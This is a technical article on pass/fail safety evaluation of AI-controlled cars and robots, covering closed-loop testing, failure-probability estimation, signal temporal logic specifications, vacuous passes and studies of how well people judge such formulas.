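# Pass/fail safety evaluation of systems with AI in the control loop

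## The closed loop, the run and the safe/unsafe verdict

Pass/fail safety evaluation tests cars, aircraft, robots and other machines that an artificial intelligence (AI) component helps control. An evaluator runs the whole machine many times, in simulation or in the physical world, checks each run against a written safety condition, and records only whether the run was safe or unsafe. The counts then support a claim about the machine, such as "at most 1% of runs are unsafe, with 95% confidence". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes such estimates as important for acceptance and certification, when someone decides whether the machine may go into service.

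### The closed loop

Engineers call such a machine a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which software and a physical process act on each other over time. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as a car with its engine and brakes. The controller reads the plant's state and outside inputs, such as the acceleration of the car in front, and issues commands. In an AI-enabled system, a trained neural network does some or all of the controller's work. Song and colleagues built such networks for nine industrial systems, including adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, a rocket landing and a steam condenser. AI can also be used before the controller, as in the system described in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), where a learned perception component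 turns camera images or laser returns into the observations on which the controller acts.

These parts form a closed loop, because a command changes the plant, the changed plant produces new sensor readings, and the new readings lead to the next command. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, put this into one line. Let $x$ be the state of the plant, $y=g(x)$ the sensor reading, and $u=h(y)$ the command that the network computes from it. The plant moves according to $\dot{x}=f(x,u)$, and substituting gives

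$$\dot{x}=f\bigl(x,\,h(g(x))\bigr).$$

The network $h$ is now part of the equation of motion, and its output at one moment helps determine its later inputs. Tuncali and colleagues argue for analysing this composed equation directly, because an analysis of the network alone needs a separate model of its environment to show anything about the safety of the whole system, and usable models of this kind are hard to get.

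The loop also includes the system's surroundings. Corso and colleagues point out that a requirement for a test vehicle not to collide with pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as much as the vehicle, so the evaluator has to test the two together.

### Why a component score does not settle the matter

Developers usually score an AI component by itself before they put it in a car. An object detector's score might be the share of objects it finds in a set of labelled images. Such scores are easy to obtain and repeat, and they can reveal clear problems, such as a detector missing half of all pedestrians. But they don't establish whether the whole system is safe, partly because the same error can be harmless or fatal depending on the state of the car at that moment.

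Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, demonstrated this on a simulated emergency-braking system. Radar measures the gap to an obstacle up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the car depends on a camera and a neural network that decides whether there is a vehicle ahead. They looked for pictures that the network got wrong and then simulated the drive that followed. The error led to a collision when the car started at 25 mph and 40 m from the obstacle, but not at 25 mph and 45 m or at 24 mph and 35 m, so starting closer to the obstacle was not always worse. They then took another case that ended in a collision, at 27 mph and 45 m, and shifted the obstacle sideways in the picture to a position where the network recognised it. The car then avoided the obstacle from the same speed and distance. One error in a second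 network, Inception-v3, occurred at a distance of less than 5 m, where the braking system does not use the camera, so it could not affect the outcome.

To find where the network's classifications affect safety, Dreossi and colleagues simulated the car with a perfect classifier and again with one that is always wrong. Some starting conditions are safe with either classifier, and others end in a collision even with the perfect one. The rest form a "region of uncertainty", where the car is safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the one that is always wrong. Only in this region can a classification error turn a safe run into an unsafe one. An accuracy figure is an average over images, whether or not they come from this region. In the second case study, the network had 95% accuracy on its validation images, yet most of the misclassified pictures that the researchers tried in simulation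 made the car hit a cow. The researchers had searched for those pictures, so the result shows that collisions can happen despite high accuracy, but not how often they would.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard detection scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m straight ahead on a collision course. They computed how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error in two large datasets of recorded driving, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The percentages depend on the thresholds. Kaul and colleagues also say that their measures are no substitute for closed-loop validation, since no car in the recordings reacted to the errors.

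Feedback widens the gap. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car. They measured how far each network's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, then let each network drive. Among the better-scoring half, in a town new to them, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar steering error, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. An average can hide one large mistake in the middle of a turn that decides the outcome. It also hides the order of the errors, which matters because small errors that alternate left and right make the car wobble slightly, while equally small errors in the same direction carry it off the road.

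A recorded drive also contains only the situations that the expert got into, whereas a closed-loop test judges a driving system on the states that the system itself brings about. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this difference as a structural reason why the two kinds of test disagree. Codevilla and colleagues found evidence for it. The correlation rose to 0.77 when they added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed off course.

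Newer scores on recorded data predict closed-loop results better, though the evidence is thin. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that had taken both kinds of test. Distance from the expert's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving score (−0.36 across seven systems). A composite score that includes collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, while its collision component alone had a correlation of 0.45. Eight systems is a small sample, and the closed-loop score deducts points for slow driving, so it measures general driving quality and is a poor stand-in for safety. The system with the best collision component came third on the composite score and fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

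The rest of the controller can also compensate for a perception error or mishandle a hazard that was perceived correctly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models hazards at intersections mathematically and finds that accident risk depends mainly on how often the driving policy, which chooses the manoeuvre, mishandles hazards. In the model, a late detection causes an accident only if the policy then fails on the same hazard. That result assumes that perception failures are rare.

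A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the opposite case, a detection that did not help. An automated test car struck a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar had detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), but the software changed its classification of her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, whenever the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it treated her as travelling in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. A score based only on whether the sensors registered an object would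 have counted this detection as a success.

### From a run to a failure probability

Evaluators therefore test the loop as a whole. A small example introduces the vocabulary. An AI-controlled car approaches a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, and it brakes. Let $M$ be the stopping margin, the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian's position when the car stops. A negative $M$ means that the car would have stopped beyond that position, so it hit the pedestrian. Suppose that $M$ is normally distributed across approaches, with an invented mean of 3 m and standard deviation of 1 m.

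A *run* is one execution of the whole closed loop from a start to a defined end. In this example, it lasts from the pedestrian's first step into the road until the car has stopped. The *trajectory* is the record of the run's signals over time, such as positions, speeds and brake pressure. Runs differ because their starting conditions and disturbances differ (the car's initial speed, the grip of the road, the light). The evaluator draws these from a probability distribution called the *scenario distribution*. The distribution of $M$ therefore depends on both the car and the scenario distribution, and would be different for the same car on wetter roads.

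The *specification* is the written condition that a trajectory must meet to count as safe. In the example it is $M\ge 0$. The *operator* is whoever sets the specification for the evaluation, whether the developer, the company that deploys the car or a public authority. Applying the specification to a trajectory gives the *verdict*, a single bit that is either safe or unsafe. The *failure probability* $p$ is the chance that a run drawn from the scenario distribution is judged unsafe.

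In symbols, let $w$ stand for everything drawn at random for one run, let $\tau(w)$ be the resulting trajectory, and let $Z$ be 1 if $\tau(w)$ violates the specification and 0 if it does not. Then

$$p=\mathbb{E}[Z]=1\cdot P(Z=1)+0\cdot P(Z=0)=P(Z=1).$$

The expected value of a 0/1 variable is the probability that it equals 1, so the fraction of runs that are unsafe estimates $p$. Corso and colleagues define failure probability this way, as the expected value of an indicator of failure. For the braking car, the mean of $M$ is three standard deviations above zero, so $p=P(M<0)\approx 0.00135$, or about one run in 740.

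### Three uses of the verdict

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that use the verdict differently. *Falsification* is the search for any $w$ that produces an unsafe run. One is enough, and it gives developers a specific failure to fix. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the unsafe run with the highest probability under the scenario distribution, because a failure that requires a rare combination of events matters less than one that requires only a damp road. If $M$ were the only random quantity in the braking example, the most likely failure would be a car that overshoots slightly, because the normal density falls steadily as $M$ decreases from 3 m through zero. *Failure probability estimation* is the task of estimating how often unsafe runs occur in total.

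The three answers can disagree. Finding one failure shows that $p$ is above zero, provided the scenario can occur, but almost nothing else about its size. A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence unless the evaluator can say how much of the space of scenarios it covered. Only the estimate of $p$ supports a claim such as "at most 1% of runs are unsafe", and it takes the most work of the three when failures are rare. An evaluator who made 1,000 independent runs of the braking car would have about one chance in four of seeing no failure, which is why such claims carry a stated confidence.

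### The verdict on a run and the decision on a system

People use the word "safe" for both a run and a system, which hides that the evaluation discards detail twice. For each run, the specification uses a threshold in metres to reduce the whole trajectory to a verdict of safe or unsafe. After many runs, the operator reduces the system's failure probability to a yes or a no by comparing it with a *tolerance*, the largest failure probability that the operator accepts.

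In the braking car example, the two can change independently. With a tolerance of 1%, the operator accepts the car because its failure probability is 0.135%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the operator rejects it, although the runs and their verdicts are the same. If the operator instead keeps the 1% tolerance but requires the car to stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian, many verdicts on the same runs change from safe to unsafe. The failure probability rises to $P(M<1)\approx 0.023$, which exceeds the tolerance, so the operator rejects the car.

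The distinction matters for an objection raised in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering. The report calls it "a common misconception" that a system is either safe or unsafe. It defines risk as a function of how frequent and how severe harm is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level varies with context, so the same aircraft may face different limits in commercial and military use.

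As worded, the objection is about systems, and so about the decision to accept or reject them. It barely weakens that decision, because the committee's own definition also ends in a comparison with a limit, which gives a yes or a no. The definition does rule out reading the yes as "free of risk", or as a property that the car keeps when the context changes. The objection is a bigger problem for the verdict on a single run, which the committee does not discuss. If risk includes severity, a car that touches the pedestrian at walking pace contributes less risk than one that hits her at 40 mph, but under the specification $M\ge 0$ each counts as one unsafe run. An operator can compare $p$ with a tolerance and stay within the committee's definition only if the unsafe event is defined narrowly enough that its instances are about equally bad, or if another part of the evaluation accounts for severity.

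### Why evaluators want one bit

Despite that loss, a binary verdict is attractive, largely for statistical reasons. A 0/1 variable has a single unknown, $p$. If the runs are independent draws from one scenario distribution, the number of unsafe runs among $n$ follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $p$, whatever the plant, network or hazard. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Verdicts under that rule go into the same formulas as verdicts on a braking car. The evaluator does not need to know that $M$ is normal or look inside the network. Corso and colleagues consider evaluating a system without looking inside it the only feasible approach for many large systems.

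The other attraction of a safe/unsafe verdict is that outsiders can check it. An authority or a rival company can recompute the verdict from the specification and a recorded trajectory, without the network's weights or the developer's opinion of the run. This works only if the specification is unambiguous, so evaluators often write it in temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions on signals over time. The parties have to agree only on where the limit is, whereas a graded score would require them to agree on how much worse a two-metre overshoot is than a one-metre overshoot. The outsider still has to trust that the recording is accurate and that the scenarios resemble the conditions in which the car will drive.

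## Writing a safety specification as a pass/fail formula

Before an evaluator can count unsafe runs, the operator has to turn a worry such as "the robot might hurt someone" into a condition that a computer can check against a trajectory. To do this, the operator names the harm, chooses a signal to measure, sets a threshold and a time window, and combines the conditions if there are several.

### From a hazard to a condition on signals

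Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with people, and the harm to avoid is the robot hitting someone. If the operator measured only contact force, a robot that passes close to a person at full speed without touching her would pass as safe. So the operator instead measures the robot's distance from people, $d(t)$, in metres at time $t$.

"Distance" still needs a definition. If $d$ is measured between the centres of the robot and the person, and their radii are 0.3 m and 0.25 m, they touch at $d=0.55$ m. A rule that $d$ must be at least 0.5 m would then pass a robot that is already pushing against the person. If $d$ is measured between their nearest surfaces, the same rule requires a 0.5 m gap. From here on, $d$ is that surface distance and the threshold is 0.5 m. A later section covers how the results change when the operator moves the threshold.

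The time window sets which part of the run is checked. For the corridor robot, it should be the whole run, say 60 seconds. In the benchmark of nine industrial systems by Song and colleagues, the hard safety condition for landing a rocket limits the error only between 14.8 and 15 seconds, and the one for the steam condenser applies only from 30 to 35 seconds. A late window suits a requirement about where the system ends up, but it ignores anything that happens earlier.

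The last step is to join conditions with "and", "or" and "if ... then". The operator might want the robot to keep at least 0.5 m away from people and also to stay below 1.5 m/s whenever someone is within 2 m. Adding a condition with "and" can only turn safe verdicts into unsafe ones. Putting an "if" in front of a condition can only turn unsafe verdicts into safe ones, because the condition then applies only some of the time.

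### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of requirement for programs that run several processes at once. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, for example that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A *liveness property* states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually stops. Lamport took both terms from the theory of Petri nets, where, according to his later note on the paper, they have similar but formally very different meanings. A safety property in this sense need not concern injury, so "the robot never plays music" is also a safety property.

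Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution $\sigma$ as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences, namely those that have the property. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\sigma_i\beta$ for those states followed by some infinite continuation $\beta$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

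$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P.$$

In words, every execution that violates $P$ reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy $P$. If the corridor robot comes within 0.4 m of someone at 12 seconds, the first 12 seconds of the trajectory prove the violation, whatever the robot does afterwards.

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

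$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\;\alpha\beta\in P.$$

No finite recording can refute the claim "the robot eventually reaches the loading bay", because the claim has no deadline. Even after standing still for an hour, the robot might still start moving and get there.

Many requirements mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every execution except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The executions in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are then exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because otherwise some finite beginning would have no continuation in $L$, so all its continuations would be in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Removing them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which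 contradicts the choice of $\bar P$.

If the loading-bay requirement has a deadline of 60 seconds, then 60 seconds of recording without an arrival refute it, whatever happens later. The deadline therefore makes it a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. The same holds for any condition whose time windows all have finite ends. Because real runs end, these are the conditions that an evaluator can settle from a recorded run. Engineers often call a requirement to get something done "liveness" even when it has a deadline. To keep the two ideas separate, such a requirement is called a *progress condition* here.

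### Signal temporal logic

A widely used temporal logic for measured signals is *signal temporal logic* (STL). Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, build its formulas up from the constant "true" and from comparisons of one number with one threshold, such as

$$f(\xi)\ge c .$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $f$ computes a number from the signals at one moment (such as the distance to the nearest person), and $c$ is the threshold. A comparison may also use $\le$. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, called $\varphi$ and $\psi$ below. The signs $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula $\varphi\to\psi$ means "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" and is short for $\neg\varphi\vee\psi$. The temporal operators $\mathbf{G}$, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ each have a time window $[a,b]$.

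Each formula is either true or false at each time $t$. A comparison is true at $t$ if the numbers at that moment satisfy it, and "not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings. The three temporal operators look ahead from $t$:

| Formula | Name | True at time $t$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at some time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
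| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at some time $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t$ up to, but not including, $t'$ |

A run passes if the whole formula is true at time 0 and fails otherwise. STL also has a parallel set of rules that produce a number, called the robustness, instead of true or false.

The windows move with $t$. An $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ inside an "always" covers the three seconds after each moment, not just the first three seconds of the run. Papers write this differently. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) omits $t$ from the windows in its true/false rules but includes it in its robustness rules. Its "until" also differs, requiring $\varphi$ only from the start of the window, $a$, up to and including the moment when $\psi$ becomes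 true.

Such details can change a verdict. Suppose the formula is "stay out of the zone until you reach the goal", with the window $[2,10]$, and a robot cuts through the zone at 1 second and reaches the goal at 8. The run is unsafe under the rules of Fan and colleagues, which require the robot to avoid the zone from time 0, but safe under Smith and Leahy's. Similarly, if the first condition must still be true at the moment of switching, no run can satisfy "the speed is above zero until it is zero", even when the car stops, because the speed would have to be zero and above zero at once. An operator who publishes a formula therefore needs to publish the rules for interpreting it.

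### Three requirements in full

**"Never closer than 0.5 m."** For a 60-second run this is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(d\ge 0.5).$$

By the rule for "always", the formula is true at time 0 when $d(t)\ge 0.5$ at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds. A single moment at 0.49 m makes the run unsafe. Much published work uses formulas of this simple form. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI cruise controller that must keep the car at or below 60 km/h for 30 seconds, written as $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{speed}\le 60)$.

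**"If a pedestrian appears, stop within 3 s."** Let $p(t)$ be 1 while a pedestrian is on the road ahead and 0 otherwise, and let $v(t)$ be the car's speed in m/s. Then

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\bigl((p\ge 1)\to\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(v\le 0.1)\bigr).$$

At every moment $t$ in the first 60 seconds, either there is no pedestrian on the road or the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s at some moment between $t$ and $t+3$. The formula specifies details that the English sentence left open. A speed of 0.1 m/s counts as standing still, and a stop that lasts only an instant is enough. To require a two-second stop, the operator would replace the last part with $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(v\le 0.1)$. Since a pedestrian may step out at the 60th second, the evaluator needs a recording that continues for three more seconds, or five with the longer stop.

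The formula also doesn't restrict where the car stops. A car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that brakes evenly to a standstill in 3 seconds covers 21 m. If the pedestrian is 15 m ahead, the car hits her at about 7.5 m/s, but it can still be judged safe because it stops within the three seconds. To rule out such collisions, the operator has to combine the formula with a condition on distance.

**"Reach the goal while avoiding the zone."** Let $r$ be the robot's distance from the goal and $z$ its distance from the forbidden zone, which is zero inside the zone. If arriving means coming within 0.3 m of the goal, one translation is

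$$(z>0)\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,60]}\;(r\le 0.3).$$

The robot must reach the goal within 60 seconds and must stay out of the zone up to that moment. Another translation is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}(r\le 0.3)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(z>0).$$

Suppose a robot reaches the goal at 40 seconds and drives into the zone at 50. The run is safe under the "until" formula, because the ban ends on arrival, but unsafe under the "and" formula. "While avoiding" could mean either, so the operator has to decide whether the zone is always dangerous (wet concrete, perhaps) or only off limits on the way to the goal. Alpern and Schneider use an "until" without a deadline as their example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness. Its safety part is that the robot does not enter the zone before reaching the goal, and its liveness part is that the robot eventually reaches the goal.

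### A catalogue of patterns

Operators seldom have to write a formula from scratch, because most requirements fit one of a few patterns. Song and colleagues took the requirements for their nine systems from the systems' documentation and sorted them into five patterns. The table shows each pattern applied to adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another. Every outer time window covers the first 50 seconds.

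| Pattern | Form | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ | The gap is always at least the safe distance |
| Soft safety | $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ | The speed never exceeds the speed that the user set |
| Steady state | $\mathbf{F}_I\,\mathbf{G}_{I'}\,\varphi$ | At some point the gap reaches the safe distance plus 0.2 and stays at or above that for 40 s |
| Recovery ("resilience") | $\mathbf{G}_I(\varphi\to\mathbf{F}_{I'}\,\psi)$ | Whenever the gap is below the steady-state level, it is back within 1 s |
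| Progress ("liveness") | $\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi$ | The speed is at least 1 at some point |

Hard and soft safety have the same form, but Song and colleagues use the results differently. They treat a violation of hard safety as a failure. For soft safety, they measure how far the system strays from its target, on average and at worst. For most of the systems, the target is an error of exactly zero, which no real controller can hold for a whole run. The operator therefore has to declare which of the listed formulas decide between safe and unsafe.

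Song and colleagues included the last pattern to catch overcautious controllers, which meet the safety requirements by making timid decisions. In 100 random simulations of each system, every controller to which the pattern applied did well on it, and they concluded that none was overcautious. For cruise control, at least, the test is very weak. A car passes if it reaches a speed of 1 for an instant and then stands still for the rest of the 50 seconds, or if it is already moving faster than that when the run begins, whatever it does next. A condition on the distance covered or the average speed would be harder to satisfy by accident.

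Smith and Leahy used the same building blocks in 2026 when they tested their planning software on randomly generated formulas from a fragment of STL called Capability Temporal Logic. One example requires a robot with an infrared sensor to spend 2 time units in a green region near the start, and a robot with a camera to spend 3 time units in a blue region every 10 time steps, for 100 steps. The camera requirement has the form $\mathbf{G}_{[0,100]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}$, "always eventually". The fragment has "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" but not "not" or "until", so it has no direct way to forbid a region. Smith and Leahy instead exclude the areas covered by obstacles from the map their software plans on, so a planned route cannot cross an obstacle. An evaluator of an AI-controlled robot can't assume that the robot will stay out of a forbidden region, because that is what the evaluation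 has to test. Formulas from a planning benchmark are therefore a poor template for a safety specification, even though the notation is the same.

### Passes that show little

A safe verdict can be almost no evidence of safety, even when the formula is correct STL and the computer evaluates it correctly. The simplest case is a trigger that never occurs. In a run without pedestrians, "if a pedestrian appears, stop within 3 s" is true at every moment because the "if" part is always false. Logicians call such a pass *vacuous*. Alpern and Schneider use the same fact in an argument about "leads-to" properties, in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Such a property holds on an execution in which neither event happens.

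Vacuous passes can make a bad system look good. Suppose that a pedestrian appears in 50 of 1,000 runs and the car fails to stop in 10 of those 50. The evaluator records 10 unsafe runs in 1,000, or 1%, but the car fails in 20% of the runs where a pedestrian appears. Both rates are correct, but the second better describes the risk to pedestrians. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting both the verdicts and how often the trigger occurred. Song and colleagues do something similar for their recovery pattern, scoring each run as the number of recoveries divided by the number of times the system left the steady state. The score is undefined for runs in which the system never left that state, so the evaluator has to report them separately.

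In the formula above, $p$ is 1 when a pedestrian is on the road, and the evaluator has to determine this independently of the system under test. If the evaluator takes $p$ from the car's own perception software, a car that fails to detect pedestrians never triggers the rule and passes every run. In the Tempe crash, the software never predicted that the woman would cross the car's path, so a requirement starting "if the software predicts a crossing" would have been true throughout. In simulation, the evaluator can read the pedestrian's position from the simulator. On a real road, the evaluator needs another source, such as a second set of sensors or a person who labels the recording.

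Counting triggers does not detect a system that does nothing. The newsletter Computer Things points out that such a system satisfies every safety property, since it never does anything bad. A parked car keeps to the speed limit, stays in its lane and never drives into anyone. It also passes the pedestrian rule non-vacuously. When a pedestrian appears, the rule is triggered, and the car meets the requirement to be below 0.1 m/s within three seconds because it was already stationary.

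The statement needs two qualifications. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, "reach the loading bay within 60 seconds" is also a safety property, and a parked robot violates it. So what protects against the do-nothing pass is a condition that the machine can meet only by acting, whatever the technical class of that condition. The other qualification concerns rules about distance. A parked robot violates $\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(d\ge 0.5)$ as soon as somebody walks up to it, because the formula covers the whole loop, people included. An operator who finds that unfair might apply the rule only while the robot is moving:

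$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\bigl((v>0.1)\to(d\ge 0.5)\bigr).$$

But this version gives a robot that never moves a perfect record, and a vacuous one.

The usual fix is to add a progress condition, either joined to the safety condition with "and" or kept as a separate formula. If the operator joins them, a robot that waits for a crowd to pass and arrives ten seconds late fails just as one that knocks somebody over does, and the failure probability combines lateness with injury. It is better to keep two formulas and give each its own tolerance. The evaluator then has to check both on the same runs with the same software, because otherwise a developer could pass the safety formula with a cautious setting and the progress formula with an aggressive one.

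### Operators in the wrong order

Another source of misleading passes is the order of the temporal operators. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a signal $x$ has to enter the band between −0.3 and 0.3 within 2 time units and then stay there for 8:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,8]}\bigl(|x|\le 0.3\bigr).$$

Swapping the operators gives $\mathbf{G}_{[0,8]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(|x|\le 0.3)$, which requires only that, at each moment in the first 8 time units, the signal is in the band at some point within the next 2. A signal that swings back and forth through the band once per time unit satisfies this formula without ever settling. If $x$ is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, the swapped formula passes a car that weaves across the lane, which the original formula would fail because it requires the car to settle.

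Misplaced brackets do similar damage to the pedestrian rule. Consider a run in which a pedestrian is on the road from the 5th to the 7th second and the car drives on without braking. The formula given earlier makes this run unsafe. Now move "eventually" outside the "if":

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\bigl((p\ge 1)\to(v\le 0.1)\bigr).$$

This is true when, within three seconds of every moment, the car has stopped or the road is clear. The pedestrian is gone after two seconds, so the run is safe. Or let "always" cover only the "if" part:

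$$\bigl(\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(p\ge 1)\bigr)\to\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(v\le 0.1).$$

The car then has to stop only if a pedestrian is on the road for the entire 60 seconds, and the run again counts as safe. All three formulas contain the same signals, thresholds and operators, so someone skimming them could read any of them as "if a pedestrian appears, stop within 3 s".

### Can people tell what a formula allows?

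Several experiments suggest that people don't reliably notice the difference in examples like these. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds. The project began after two of them heard a robotics researcher make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they ran three surveys with students on a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 students) and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and from the second survey on they also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Students and researchers made similar errors, most often when translating English into formulas, which is what an operator does when writing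 a specification.

An authority that receives a specification from a developer must instead judge whether it would accept every trajectory that satisfies the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested people on this task with a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while keeping away from red players, who never move. In each case, participants saw the starting position and an STL specification for blue's movements, then chose one of three answers: the specification is valid because every plan that satisfies it wins the game; it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it; or it is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

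The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. After practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give about 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, above the participants' average.

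Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly accepting a safety specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the reviewer approves a formula that lets harmful runs pass. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found signs of a similar bias, with participants having more difficulty with sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

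Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their performance. They tended to prefer the text but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their errors. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more errors either, though all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

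Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with a higher score (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who counted as familiar were highly confident in their answers, and not significantly less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were only slightly less confident when wrong. An expert's confidence in a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is correct.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real safety reviews, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply the percentages to them. The game was new to everyone. Participants earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad specification may face serious consequences. Participants also did not know how often specifications in the game were valid, while a professional usually has some sense of that. Thirteen people are too few to establish how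 well experts perform, and formal-methods researchers do not usually practise checking specifications by hand. The experiment does undermine the assumption that a formula is easy to check because its meaning is exact. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications are interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

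### Remedies

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether practice with examples helps. It used a simpler game in which one agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. One group only judged the specification, a second had to draw example paths that satisfied it before judging, and a third did the same with feedback on their paths. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Because the game was different, the rise from 45% in the earlier study is not evidence that people have become better at the task.

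Structured forms look more promising, at least for writing specifications. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface for building queries about an AI agent's behaviour, which correspond to formulas in a version of LTL for finite runs. Participants with no training in logic could express behaviours through the interface and understand the results, though some struggled with the syntax for constraints and for relations between agents. The same success rate would be less useful for safety specifications, because a small mistake in one gives wrong verdicts on thousands of runs rather than a poor search result.

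A language model could translate the English requirement into STL, which is the step where participants in *Little Tricky Logic* made most of their errors. Someone would still have to judge whether the resulting formula allows only acceptable runs, and people judged this badly in the capture-the-flag game.

Siu and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers choose among several candidate specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might weaken the bias towards "yes". Their other suggestions are to show reviewers example runs next to the formula and to train them as auditors train, by looking for ways to break rules.

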